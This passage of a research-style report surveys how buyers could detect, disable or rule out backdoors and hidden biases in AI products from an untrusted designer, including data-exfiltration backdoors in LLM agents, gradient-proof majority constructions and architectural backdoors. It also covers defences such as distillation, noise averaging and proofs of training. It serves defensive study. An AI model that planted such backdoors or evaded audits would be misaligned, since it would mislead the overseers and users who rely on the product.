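Many test models also started from a clean model that the auditor could use for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that a weight-analysis detector scored higher on some models when it subtracted a reference model's weights from those of the model under test. Its score rose from 0.90 to 0.96 for the August 2022 object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for the question-answering models, but didn't change for the game-playing agents. In 2025, Minder and colleagues found that an AI agent could identify the subject of a language model's fine-tuning much better by comparing internal values before and after fine-tuning than by asking questions.

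A reader that the designer trained from random weights has no earlier version of this kind. Analysing its weights is also harder because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same job with corresponding neurons in different places, so comparing their weights position by position is meaningless. On networks trained from random weights to recognise handwritten digits, the detector scored only 0.54. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.87. For traffic signs, sorting raised it from 0.44 to 0.90.

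Training from scratch therefore doesn't necessarily prevent detection. But the detector in those experiments was trained on more than 200 labelled networks for each task, made in the same way as the ones it was tested on. The hospital, which has only one reader, could pay someone else to train a few hundred similar ones and plant backdoors in half of them. But a detector trained on them would learn to recognise that person's backdoors, which might be very different from the designer's.

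The AuditBench models have a related limitation. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they instilled each model's behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly interpretable part of the network. A designer that trained its purchasing agent from scratch could instil a preference throughout training. Auditors might find such a preference much harder to isolate, though no test described here has measured the difference.

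### Are narrow products easier to audit?

Trigger inversion is in some ways easier on an X-ray reader than on a contract translator. The X-ray reader has only two possible answers, so it needs only two searches, one for images that should get "refer" and one for those that shouldn't. A program can also adjust an image's brightness values gradually while tracking the effect on the answer, which it can't do with the words in a contract. The hospital also has plenty of its own X-rays to use as clean examples.

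Small size also helps weight analysis. TrojAI competitors found that detection became less accurate as networks grew, with the data and type of trigger held constant. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs larger changes to fewer weights. Spare capacity seems to be what matters, because a network much larger than its task requires has room for a backdoor. Ten million weights may be more than a yes-or-no reading of X-rays needs. A hospital could ask for the smallest reader that does the job, which is also the aim of Drexler's distillation, partly because it would be easier to inspect.

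Tests that compare classes are also less useful when a model has only two answers. A common form of trigger inversion looks for one class that needs a much smaller patch than all the others. An unusual class stands out among 40 kinds of traffic sign, but with two answers there is hardly anything to compare. The test for an unusually large total in the last layer also compares classes, and the X-ray reader has only one total because it produces a single score.

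The hospital can't question the reader either, because a classifier can't describe its own behaviour or invent a user whose messages reveal its training. The three most successful AuditBench tools all made a model produce text that revealed something about its training. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that losing these tools matters less than it seems, since a language model with a narrow loyalty revealed almost nothing unless the auditor already knew whom it favoured.

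Auditors can probably find a crude backdoor in a narrow image reader, with a small trigger that works on many images, more easily than a hidden objective in a purchasing agent. That advantage doesn't extend to a constant bias, such as the slightly higher threshold for one maker's scanners. That kind of bias has no trigger, so trigger inversion has nothing to reconstruct, and TrojAI's backdoor tests didn't cover it.

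## Can hidden influence be disabled without being found?

People can disable some kinds of hidden influence without finding them, but no known method disables every kind. They can assume that a product contains something hidden, and change the product or its inputs so that the hidden function no longer works. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) repeats a comparison to hand-washing by Or Zamir, who helped to prove that undetectable backdoors exist. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. The proofs that auditors can't detect certain backdoors don't rule out such a remedy, because it doesn't depend on detection.

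### Adding noise to the input

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a remedy along with their backdoors. Instead of giving the X-ray reader an image x, the hospital makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, and averages the reader's answers. If t is the noise, with a standard deviation of ρ steps of brightness in every pixel, the hospital uses

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t)

Suppose the answers are numbers between −1 and 1. For any two images x and x′, the averages satisfy

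|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.85 · ‖x − x′‖ / ρ

This holds for any reader, however malicious. If x and x′ are close compared with ρ, their noisy copies are spread over almost the same images, so the averages must be similar. The hospital needs only about 1,060 copies to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however large the image is.

The noise also reduces accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance and the image has d pixels, the average error grows by at most 2Lρ√d. This bound depends on assumptions about the correct answers and the images, so it is less dependable than the bound on robustness.

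Suppose a 512-bit signature backdoor changes at most 513 pixels by one brightness step each, so the image moves a distance of at most about 22.6. To keep the backdoor's effect on the average below 0.25, the first bound requires noise of about 348 steps, but brightness has only 256 levels. A sharper calculation reduces the noise to about 72 steps, which is still heavy. At that level, for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the accuracy bound would guarantee less than 0.1 of extra error only if the correct score varied by less than about 0.2 across all possible X-rays.

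Adding noise may work better in practice than in theory. Noise of a step or two would scramble an ordinary signature, and the hospital can measure how accurate the reader remains instead of relying on the bound. But the hospital has to know how large the trigger might be. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a designer who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, or an error-correcting code that lets the signature survive. In the extreme case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would make the reader useless on normal images.

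Adding noise to an input and averaging the results also fails if the designer has corrupted the model's behaviour on a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax office that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The supplier could include a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Slightly altered versions of a favoured person's return would also pass, so the return would still pass after averaging.

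### Training the product further

The hospital might instead train the reader further on its own X-rays, hoping to disrupt anything hidden. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would affect the error. In the signature backdoor, the checker rejects every image the hospital has, and generally still rejects them after a slight change to one of its weights. Training therefore adjusts the rest of the reader but not the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist for this reason.

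They also prove a more general result for networks built from units that are either on or off. Take any such network N and combine three copies of it:

N′(x) = the majority answer of N₁(x), N₂(x) and N₃(x)

N′ gives the same answers as N. Changing one weight can affect only one of the copies, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the weights that count the votes don't alter the result either. For every input x and every weight wᵢ,

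∂N′(x)/∂wᵢ = 0

so gradient descent has no direction in which to move, and N′ stays the same after any number of steps. It is about three times as large as N and one layer deeper.

A hospital would probably notice if its reader learned nothing from further training, but it would be less likely to notice a frozen signature checker inside a reader that otherwise learns normally. The proof also covers only gradient descent on errors in the network's answers. Another remedy, fine-pruning, removes parts of the network before training the rest. Removing units that never respond to ordinary images might well destroy a signature checker, unless the designer had combined it with units needed for diagnosis.

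Most planted behaviour has not been proven to persist. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well backdoors in software agents survived further training. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in code, the agent sent a file of passwords to an outside address. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on 5,000 clean records of completed tasks and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving programming problems.

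Before the clean training, the ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. The researchers also tested a version that the attacker, who had no access to the developer's data, had strengthened before release. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each backdoor still worked.

| Model size | Ordinary, after clean examples | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after clean examples | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
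|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Training on clean examples removed much of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In another test, where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 cases, that rise could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not determine its cause. Without the trigger, agents never produced the harmful command in the 100 clean cases.

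A buyer might still have noticed something wrong with the largest model. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems before anyone tampered with it, but only 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor, and the later training didn't restore its ability. The 7-billion-parameter model's 76% is more worrying because a buyer would have seen no such drop. The clean version solved none of the problems, and after all the training the model solved 9% with either backdoor.

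### Copying the answers into a fresh model

Further training starts from the designer's weights, but the hospital could instead discard them and keep only the reader's answers. It would run the reader on a large collection of unlabelled X-rays, record the answers, and train a new network to reproduce them, starting from random weights that the hospital chose itself. This is also called distillation, but in Drexler's version the AI under suspicion does the rewriting.

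The argument for this remedy is simple when the backdoor uses signatures. On the hospital's own images, the backdoored reader almost certainly gives the same answers as the original classifier, so the new network turns out as it would have if the hospital had copied the original. The copy does not depend on which signing key the designer had, or whether the designer had one at all.

Copying fails if the trigger occurs in the images or text that the hospital uses. It also fails against a standing bias, such as the one against a maker's scanners, because the new network learns the bias from the reader's ordinary answers. The new network could also pick up other traits from those answers, but this is less likely when the two networks start from different random weights.

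The hospital would also have to be able to train a reader, but it would still save the cost of having doctors label the images, which may be much of the reason for buying the designer's reader. Chance determines the new reader's behaviour wherever the unlabelled images don't, so the new reader may have flaws, but the designer won't have chosen them.

### Asking about other inputs

One remedy leaves the specialised system unchanged but sends it several random-looking questions instead of the real one, then works out the answer from the replies. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapted this method from random self-reduction, a 1980s technique for correcting programs that are right on most inputs but wrong on some.

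For a function f with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), the reduction is

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose the specification is f(x) = 7x, where x is a whole number from 0 to 100 and arithmetic wraps around at 101, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The correct output for x = 20 is 39, because 7 × 20 = 140 and 140 − 101 = 39. The designer delivers a product g that is correct everywhere except at 20, where it returns 0.

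The user wants the answer for 20 but doesn't submit 20. Instead, the user draws a random number r, say 90, and asks about r and 20 + r:

g(20 + 90) = g(9) = 63

g(90) = 24

63 − 24 = 39

The answer is correct, even though the product would have given a wrong answer if asked directly about 20. The method fails only if one of the two questions is 20, which happens when r is 0 or 20, a 2 in 101 chance. If the user repeats the procedure 11 times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is about 1 in 40 million.

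This works because r and 20 + r are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so neither question alone reveals which answer the user wants. A designer can make a few answers wrong, but it can't target a question the product never receives. If it makes many answers wrong, an ordinary accuracy test will detect them.

Most specialised systems don't work with numbers that wrap around. If the inputs are points in a bounded region, such as lists of brightness values between 0 and 255, x + r may lie outside the region, where nobody has tested the system. Even if x + r lies inside, its distribution depends on x, so the designer might have corrupted the answers in the part of the region where x + r tends to fall.

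Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing two points on a straight line from x, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. Let the points u and v lie at distances a and b from x. If f is linear, perhaps with a constant added, its values change at a steady rate along the line, so the user can extend the line back to x:

estimate of f(x) = (b·g(u) − a·g(v)) / (b − a)

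The user repeats this and takes the median, so a few wildly wrong answers don't matter.

Small errors in the product's answers matter. When there are many inputs, almost all the region's volume lies near its edge, so both points tend to be far from x and close to each other. Dividing by the small difference b − a then multiplies any error in the answers by roughly n, the number of inputs. In the theorem, the product's answers must usually be accurate to within δ/20n for the final answer to be accurate to within δ. With 10,000 inputs, they must be 200,000 times as accurate as the final answer.

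A refined version reduces the multiplication to about n⁰·⁹, or about 4,000 for 10,000 inputs. It assumes any errors in the true labels are random rather than malicious, and it uses some labelled examples to measure and subtract any constant error the designer may have introduced. The corrected answers are right on average for every input. The designer could still make them vary more, but it couldn't push them consistently in one direction.

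### Where the guarantee holds

These guarantees depend on the true answers that the product is supposed to learn, not on how the designer built it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three families of functions, all with inputs spread uniformly over a known set:

| True answers are close to | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Two points on a line through the input | Errors grow about n times |
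| A polynomial of degree k | k + 1 points on such a line | Errors grow about (nk²)ᵏ times |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | Recover the function's structure and refit it | The product must be very accurate |

For polynomials, the growth in error quickly becomes prohibitive. With 10,000 inputs and degree 2, it is around 1.6 billion, ignoring a constant factor.

The Fourier-heavy method produces a whole clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. If each yes-or-no input is represented as +1 or −1, any function of the inputs is a sum of terms, each a coefficient times the product of some of the inputs. A function is τ-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size. The method queries the delivered model to find which terms have large coefficients, then discards the model's coefficients and estimates new ones from labelled examples.

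The designer can't disguise the list of terms without making the model inaccurate. If the model and the true answers are both close enough to the same τ-heavy function, no coefficient in the model can be wrong by more than τ/3. Every real term therefore has a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 and every absent one has at most τ/3, so a cut-off at τ/2 separates them. The hospital gets the same list from any sufficiently accurate model, so the model it builds is almost independent of which accurate model the designer delivered.

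That is a much stronger result than stopping a trigger, because the designer can no longer choose among accurate models. This removes any standing bias in the delivered model and any message hidden in its weights.

However, the theorem requires the model to be very accurate. For yes-or-no answers, the error rate can be at most (τ/12)². If a rule depends on only three yes-or-no inputs, τ is at least 1/4, so an error rate of 1 in 2,304 is allowed. With 1,024 inputs and rules that depend on up to ten of them, τ could be as low as 1/512, which would allow only about 1 error in 38 million cases.

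These techniques need the true answers to follow some pattern, because otherwise the answers to other questions can't help determine the answer to the one that matters. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that a method that only queries the product can't in general do better than learning from random examples if it has to work for every distribution of inputs. They call their results preliminary evidence that these techniques could eventually work on real systems.

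An AI that reads chest X-rays meets almost none of the conditions. A uniformly random image looks like static, and there is no reason to expect sensible answers about static from a system trained on X-rays. The diagnosis is also far from a linear function of pixel brightness. A product that predicts how many beds a ward will need by adding up weighted measurements comes closer, but a hospital with enough records could easily fit that formula itself. The method is more useful for rules that depend on a few unknown inputs among many, because researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn these rules from random examples alone.

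### Judging one input at a time

Someone who has the input that the product is about to process has more to work with than an auditor who has only the product, because that input may be the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, formalise this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a clean function f from a class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
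2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from the source.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as it likes. The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, it could label the odd function "clean" and the normal one "backdoored", and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

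A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how freely the functions in F can vary. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defender's winning strategy resembles copying. The defender trains a new model on random inputs labelled by the function it received, uses that model to predict the answer for the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's answer, the defender flags the input. Each sample must be small enough that it will probably miss the inputs the attacker changed.

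Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender uses about 200,000 inputs in each round, so there is at most a 20% chance that any of them is corrupted. A well-chosen learning method mispredicts an uncorrupted function at most 0.5% of the time (1,000/200,000). With enough rounds, the proof shows that the defender has at least about a 98.5% chance of winning.

Even this defender can fail when the class has a much larger VC dimension. The attacker changes the answer to only one input. Every combination of answers is equally plausible for an honest function, so the defender can't use the other answers to infer the original.

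When the defender's computing time is limited, the same strategy still works for any class of functions that an efficient method can learn from examples. But it fails for circuits in general, which can express any efficient computation. Christiano and colleagues prove this assuming one-way functions and the kind of program obfuscation described earlier. Their clean function uses a secret key to produce answers that look random, and the attacker delivers the function in obfuscated form. In the backdoored version, the attacker replaces the key with one that works everywhere except at the trigger, and stores the wrong answer for that input. An efficient defender can't tell that the stored answer is wrong, even when given the trigger, because the right answer would look just as random.

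The theorem shows that no efficient defence works for every product, but it does not rule out defences that work for a narrower class. It is an open question whether one exists for circuits with few layers.

Decision trees are such a class, at least when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and returns the answer stored at the end of the path, which is called a leaf. The defence counts the tests the tree applied to the suspicious input and flags the input if there were too many.

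Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most 1 in 2⁴⁰ answers. A leaf reached after k questions covers 1 in 2ᵏ inputs. If the clean tree reaches its answer for the trigger in a questions and the backdoored tree in b, the two trees give different answers on at least 1 in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ inputs. So a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the two paths must have 20 or more questions. But fewer than 1 in 1,000 random inputs lead to such a long path in the clean tree. A defender that rejects every path of 20 or more questions is right more than 99.9% of the time. It needs no sample inputs, and the check takes no longer than using the tree.

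Real patients' answers to a triage questionnaire are not uniformly random, so a rare illness might also lead to a long path through the tree. The hospital could have a nurse review those cases, which would be sensible even if the tree contained no hidden influence.

### What suits a narrow product

For the X-ray reader, training a fresh network to copy its answers looks like the best of these remedies. The hospital has plenty of images, the answers are simple, and nobody has to guess the size of the trigger. The hospital could also keep the original reader and send a patient to a doctor whenever the two networks disagree. If they disagreed on 3% of 200 images a day, doctors would have six more images to check each day. This resembles the winning strategy in the run-time game, but that strategy's guarantee doesn't apply here, because someone with a signing key alters an image deliberately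 rather than relying on one being picked at random.

Adding noise takes little effort and can help against small, fragile triggers. Further training is less useful against triggers, but it has an advantage over copying when the model has a standing bias. Such a bias affects the hospital's ordinary images, so training on correctly labelled examples can correct it. The hospital would need labels that don't come from the designer, such as diagnoses confirmed by later tests. Even then, label errors could easily hide a bias that changes one answer in a thousand.

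The purchasing agent is harder to protect. Adding noise doesn't suit written messages, and further training may not help, since a strengthened backdoor often survived it in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. The hospital could train another company's language model to imitate the agent's decisions. That might remove the response to a rare trigger, but a preference for one supplier would show in many routine orders, and the new agent would learn the preference from them.

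## Can the designer be made to deliver something that can be checked?

People can require the designer to deliver more than a finished set of weights, and some of the things they can require are much easier to check than weights. The table compares four such requirements, none of which removes the need for trust entirely.

| What the designer must deliver | What this rules out | Main cost | What people still have to trust |
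|---|---|---|---|
| A training recipe, which people run with their own random numbers | Tampering with random numbers or directly with weights | The buyer pays for the training | The data, the network's design and the training software |
| A proof of average performance | A product that is less accurate than claimed | Labelled test cases | The product's behaviour on rare inputs |
| Readable code with a machine-checked proof | Any behaviour that breaks the specification | Writing an exact specification | The specification and the proof checker |
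| A product that matches an independent version | Additions that only one supplier made | At least two suppliers | That the suppliers share no fault or plan |

### A recipe instead of weights

A training recipe lists the network's design, the training data, and settings such as the number of training steps. If the hospital runs the recipe itself, the finished reader is

h = Train(design, data, settings; r)

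where r stands for the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the images. The designer chooses everything before the semicolon, and the hospital chooses r.

This defeats any backdoor that depends only on tampering with the random numbers. In the deep-network construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, the designer must generate the first layer to fit its key. If the hospital generates the layer, the key works no better than any other random pattern. The designer also can no longer train fifty readers and deliver the one it prefers.

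If the hospital still wants the designer's computers to do the training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to protect the random numbers. The hospital can supply them, the designer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

Joint generation works like tossing a coin by telephone. The designer chooses a bit a and sends it in sealed form, so the designer can't change it later. The hospital then announces a random bit b. The designer reveals a, and both sides use a ⊕ b, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Because the designer had to choose a before seeing b, the result is random whatever the value of a.

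The designer must also fix the recipe before it learns the random numbers. Otherwise, it could try thousands of small changes to the recipe and keep one that produces a reader it likes. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) suggests using a public value that is hard to guess, such as a lottery result, to generate test data. The hospital could similarly draw r from next week's lottery.

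### What a recipe can still hide

A recipe can contain a backdoor in the network's design. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a trigger detector into a network's structure instead of its weights. Training could not change the detector, so the backdoor survived retraining from scratch. A hospital that ran such a recipe would build the backdoor itself, even if it used its own random numbers. But a network's design is a fairly short program that an engineer can read, and the hospital can insist on a published design that many others use.

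The training data are harder to inspect. The designer could add images with a faint pattern and label them all "do not refer". Kaneko's result limits this method, since a network can't learn a trigger from poisoned labels if the trigger is too hard for anyone to learn. A simple trigger would still work. The designer could also create a standing bias, which needs no trigger, by labelling borderline images from one maker's scanners differently. A reader trained on those labels will tend to be biased whatever random numbers the hospital uses.

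The recipe might also start from a model that the designer has already trained. The hospital's random numbers would then affect only the last stage of training, and anything hidden in the starting model might survive. An X-ray reader can avoid this problem by starting from random weights. Few hospitals could afford to train a purchasing agent's language model that way, so the hospital would probably have to choose a starting model from a source it trusts more than the designer.

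A strict recipe tightly restricts the designer. Suppose the hospital supplies the images and labels, and the designer may choose only among 20 published network designs, 10 step sizes and 5 ways of varying the training images. That makes 1,000 recipes, so the choice carries about 10 bits, while a delivered set of weights holds 320 million bits. Ten bits are enough to pick a recipe whose readers tend to be biased in one direction, but far too few to encode a 256-bit signing key. If the designer may also decide which of 100,000 images to leave out, its choices can carry up to 100,000 more bits.

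Such strict limits suit a hospital that already knows what a good recipe looks like. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verification is considerably harder when the provider supplies expertise as well as computing power, and they leave that case to future work. If the hospital writes the training program, that program defines the correct result, but if the designer writes it, a proof of correct training shows only that the designer followed its own instructions. The harder case would be the usual one, because people would turn to a general AI largely for its expertise.

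A good record of the work would help. Drexler recommends storing backups during development and recording the steps that led to each result, so that people can repeat those steps and vary them. For instance, the hospital could replace the designer's labels with its own, retrain the reader, and see which answers change.

### Proving that the training followed the recipe

The simplest way for the hospital to check a reader with 10 million weights is to run the training recipe itself. For a large language model, the hospital might be unable to afford the training, or the company that owns the designer might refuse to disclose the data. In either case, the designer could do the training and prove that it followed the recipe.

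One method is a zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the weights, which are short cryptographic fingerprints that it can't later match to different data or weights. It then produces a certificate that the stated program produced those weights from those data. Anyone can check the certificate without repeating the training or learning anything else about the data.

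Several teams have built such systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the resources that some of them need, including Kaizen and ZKAudit. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports on another, zkDL. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes the proof smaller by training only a small addition to an existing model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) replaces the full proof with random checks.

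| System | Model | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per training step |
| ZKAudit | Image network, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds per step |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Small addition to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Training Witnesses | Language model, 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

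If training the hospital's reader took 20,000 steps, proving them would take about 204 days with Kaizen and less than six hours with zkDL. This comparison is rough because the two systems worked on different networks. Checking a proof is fast, taking 130 milliseconds with Kaizen.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that making a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. The hospital could use the same amount of computing to run the recipe thousands of times. A proof is therefore worth making mainly when the hospital isn't allowed to see the data.

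Commitments also let an auditor ask questions later. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZKAudit lets auditors request the value of any function of the committed data or weights. The hospital could ask how often images from each maker's scanners carry the label "refer" without seeing anyone's X-ray. An unusual rate for one maker wouldn't prove bias, since its scanners may serve different patients, but it would give the hospital a reason to investigate that maker's images.

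Liu and Sharma's method needs much less computation because it repeats only about 1% of the training steps. At every step, it records fingerprints of the weights before and after and a hash of the training data. It then picks steps at random and checks that the declared training program leads from one recorded state to the next. The auditor has the complete starting state, so the designer can't secretly substitute other initial weights.

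Random checks work well against poisoned data, because poisoning usually takes many steps. If 500 steps used undeclared data, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A designer that can write weights directly might need only one false step to insert a finished signature checker. If random replay were the only safeguard, it would miss that step 99% of the time. The hospital would have to replay nearly all the steps to catch a single false one reliably.

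The method also depends on a sealed program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program, and they call this an engineering assumption. The assumption is least safe when the trainer is an AI that understands software better than its auditors do. Trusted hardware is a possible alternative, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that the hardware's guarantees depend on it being isolated and free of leaks, and calls it an incomplete trust boundary.

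### A proof of average performance

Even a perfect proof of training can't reveal that the training data were skewed, so the buyer could instead ask for a proof about the resulting model. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) examines when checking a model takes less data than training one. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited resources questions a more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier, while a dishonest one has only a small chance of doing so.

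The claim to be proved is

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

Here L(h) is the risk defined earlier, the model's average error on inputs from the hospital's own source. L(H) is the lowest average error any model in a chosen class H can reach, and ε is the shortfall the hospital will accept. The hospital can estimate L(h) from a modest number of labelled X-rays, but L(H) is harder. As Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out, a model with an error of 15% may be excellent or very poor for its class.

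A simple example shows how a prover, here the designer, can help. Suppose a program reports illness whenever a blood measurement is above some threshold. The designer names a value a and claims that 8% of all patients are ill and measure below a, and another 8% are healthy and measure above it. To check this claim, the hospital needs only enough patients to estimate the two percentages. If the claim is true, every threshold is wrong for at least 8% of patients, because a threshold at a or higher misses the ill patients below a, and one at a or lower wrongly flags the healthy patients above it. A threshold at exactly a is wrong for 16%, so it makes at most twice as many errors as the best threshold.

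Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues extend this idea to functions with many thresholds, for which checking takes much less data than learning. They also describe a class of functions for which checking takes almost as much data as learning, so a buyer can't assume that checking will take much less.

Couteau and colleagues reduce the work a verifier must do to confirm an accuracy figure. In their simplest protocol, the verifier sends the prover a list of test cases, the prover returns a result for each, and the verifier checks a few of the results itself. Ignoring constant factors, confirming an error rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 cases, of which the verifier has to evaluate only about 100. To shift the average by one point, the prover has to lie about at least 1% of the cases, and 300 random checks would catch at least one of those lies about 95% of the time.

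That saves a lot of work if a radiologist has to judge every image, but radiologists don't always agree. Couteau and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the tolerated gap is more than twice the average disagreement between the two sides' scores. If the hospital's doctors and the designer's labels disagree on 3% of images, the tolerated gap has to exceed six percentage points, which is too coarse for most medical purposes.

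Liang and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models whose weights are secret. The owner commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the owner proves how well the committed model predicts them. Because the weights are fixed first, the owner can't adapt the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up the timings of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer.

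None of these proofs can exclude a rare trigger, because they concern averages. A signature backdoor leaves the average error practically unchanged, so the designer wouldn't have to cheat in the proof, since its claim about average accuracy would be true.

Couteau and colleagues also show how to certify average-case robustness, but this doesn't help either if the changes to the inputs are random, because a random change has almost no chance of producing a valid signature. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) offers proofs for computations that use human judgement, which many specialised products would need. In one of its two settings, the result must stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. A statement about average accuracy can meet that condition, but a statement that no image triggers a wrong answer can't, because a single judgement could reverse it.

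### Readable code with a machine-checked proof

A proof can rule out a rare trigger only if it covers every possible input. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building powerful AI systems that come with proofs that they meet human-written specifications. An untrusted AI can produce the code and the proof by any method, because a simple program can check the proof. Some proof checkers are a few hundred lines long, so people can inspect them closely. People then don't have to rely on the designer's honesty for anything the specification covers.

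*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that, under the world model, the system meets the specification. A valid proof may still give false assurance if the world model is wrong. People also have to examine the specification and the world model, since a designer that writes them could leave out the case it would exploit.

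Suppose the hospital orders a program that sorts patient records by date. The specification requires the output to contain exactly the same records as the input, with the dates in order. A proof that the program meets this specification for all inputs rules out a trigger that drops a record or misplaces a date. But if ten records have the same date, the program can put them in 3,628,800 different orders, enough to carry almost 22 bits of a hidden message. The hospital can close this channel by adding a rule that fixes the order of records with the same date.

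AI systems can already write a good deal of verified code. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for code with proofs that it met them. The success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't show which language is easiest.

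The main objection is that many useful tasks have no formal specification. Nobody can define, in terms of pixel values, which X-rays show disease. If the hospital could write such a definition, it would have little need to train a system to read them. Translating a contract well and choosing a good supplier have no formal definition either.

One reply is to prove a narrower property. For an image x and a change of size γ, the hospital could require that

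h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

A program can prove that no small change to an image will alter the model's answer, and it doesn't need a definition of disease to do so. Using the model's weights, it starts with the range of values that each pixel might take and works out, layer by layer, the range that the score might take. If that whole range is on one side of the threshold, the answer can't change. The certifiers discussed earlier couldn't do this because they only submitted images.

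The hospital could run such a check on every image before accepting the reader's answer. Suppose someone has altered a patient's X-ray by less than γ to change the answer. The original image is then within γ of the altered one and gets a different answer, so a sound check can't certify the altered image. The check works even if nobody can detect the backdoor in the weights, as long as the hospital sets γ large enough.

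Those earlier certifiers faced the same difficulty. If no efficient program can tell backdoored weights from honest ones, an efficient check that fails on almost every image for a backdoored reader must also fail on almost every image for an honest one. The hospital would therefore have to order a reader for which the check succeeds on most ordinary X-rays, and accept any loss of accuracy this causes.

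*Certified but Private* (2026) combines guarantees of this kind with zero-knowledge proofs, for buyers who can't see the weights. For networks that recognise handwritten digits and have only 20 neurons per layer, making a proof took 45 to 116 seconds, all but about 0.01 seconds of it for cryptography. For a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the proof took 107 seconds, including 16 for calculations other than cryptography. A hospital that can read the weights could skip the cryptography, but AI systems that read X-rays are larger than any of these networks.

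The hospital could also prove something about the system around the reader. For example, verified code could ensure that the reader only affects the order in which doctors see the images, and that a doctor sees every image within a day. A backdoor could still delay a patient by up to a day, but it couldn't cause anyone to be sent home without a doctor seeing their images. The drawback is that the reader would no longer save doctors from looking at healthy patients' X-rays.

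Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a more ambitious answer, which is to let a neural network learn the task and then extract what it learned as readable code. Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried this on 62 small algorithmic tasks and obtained working Python programs for 32 of them. Those tasks had exact answers, so it is unclear whether the method could work for a skill like reading X-rays, which may depend on thousands of faint visual cues.

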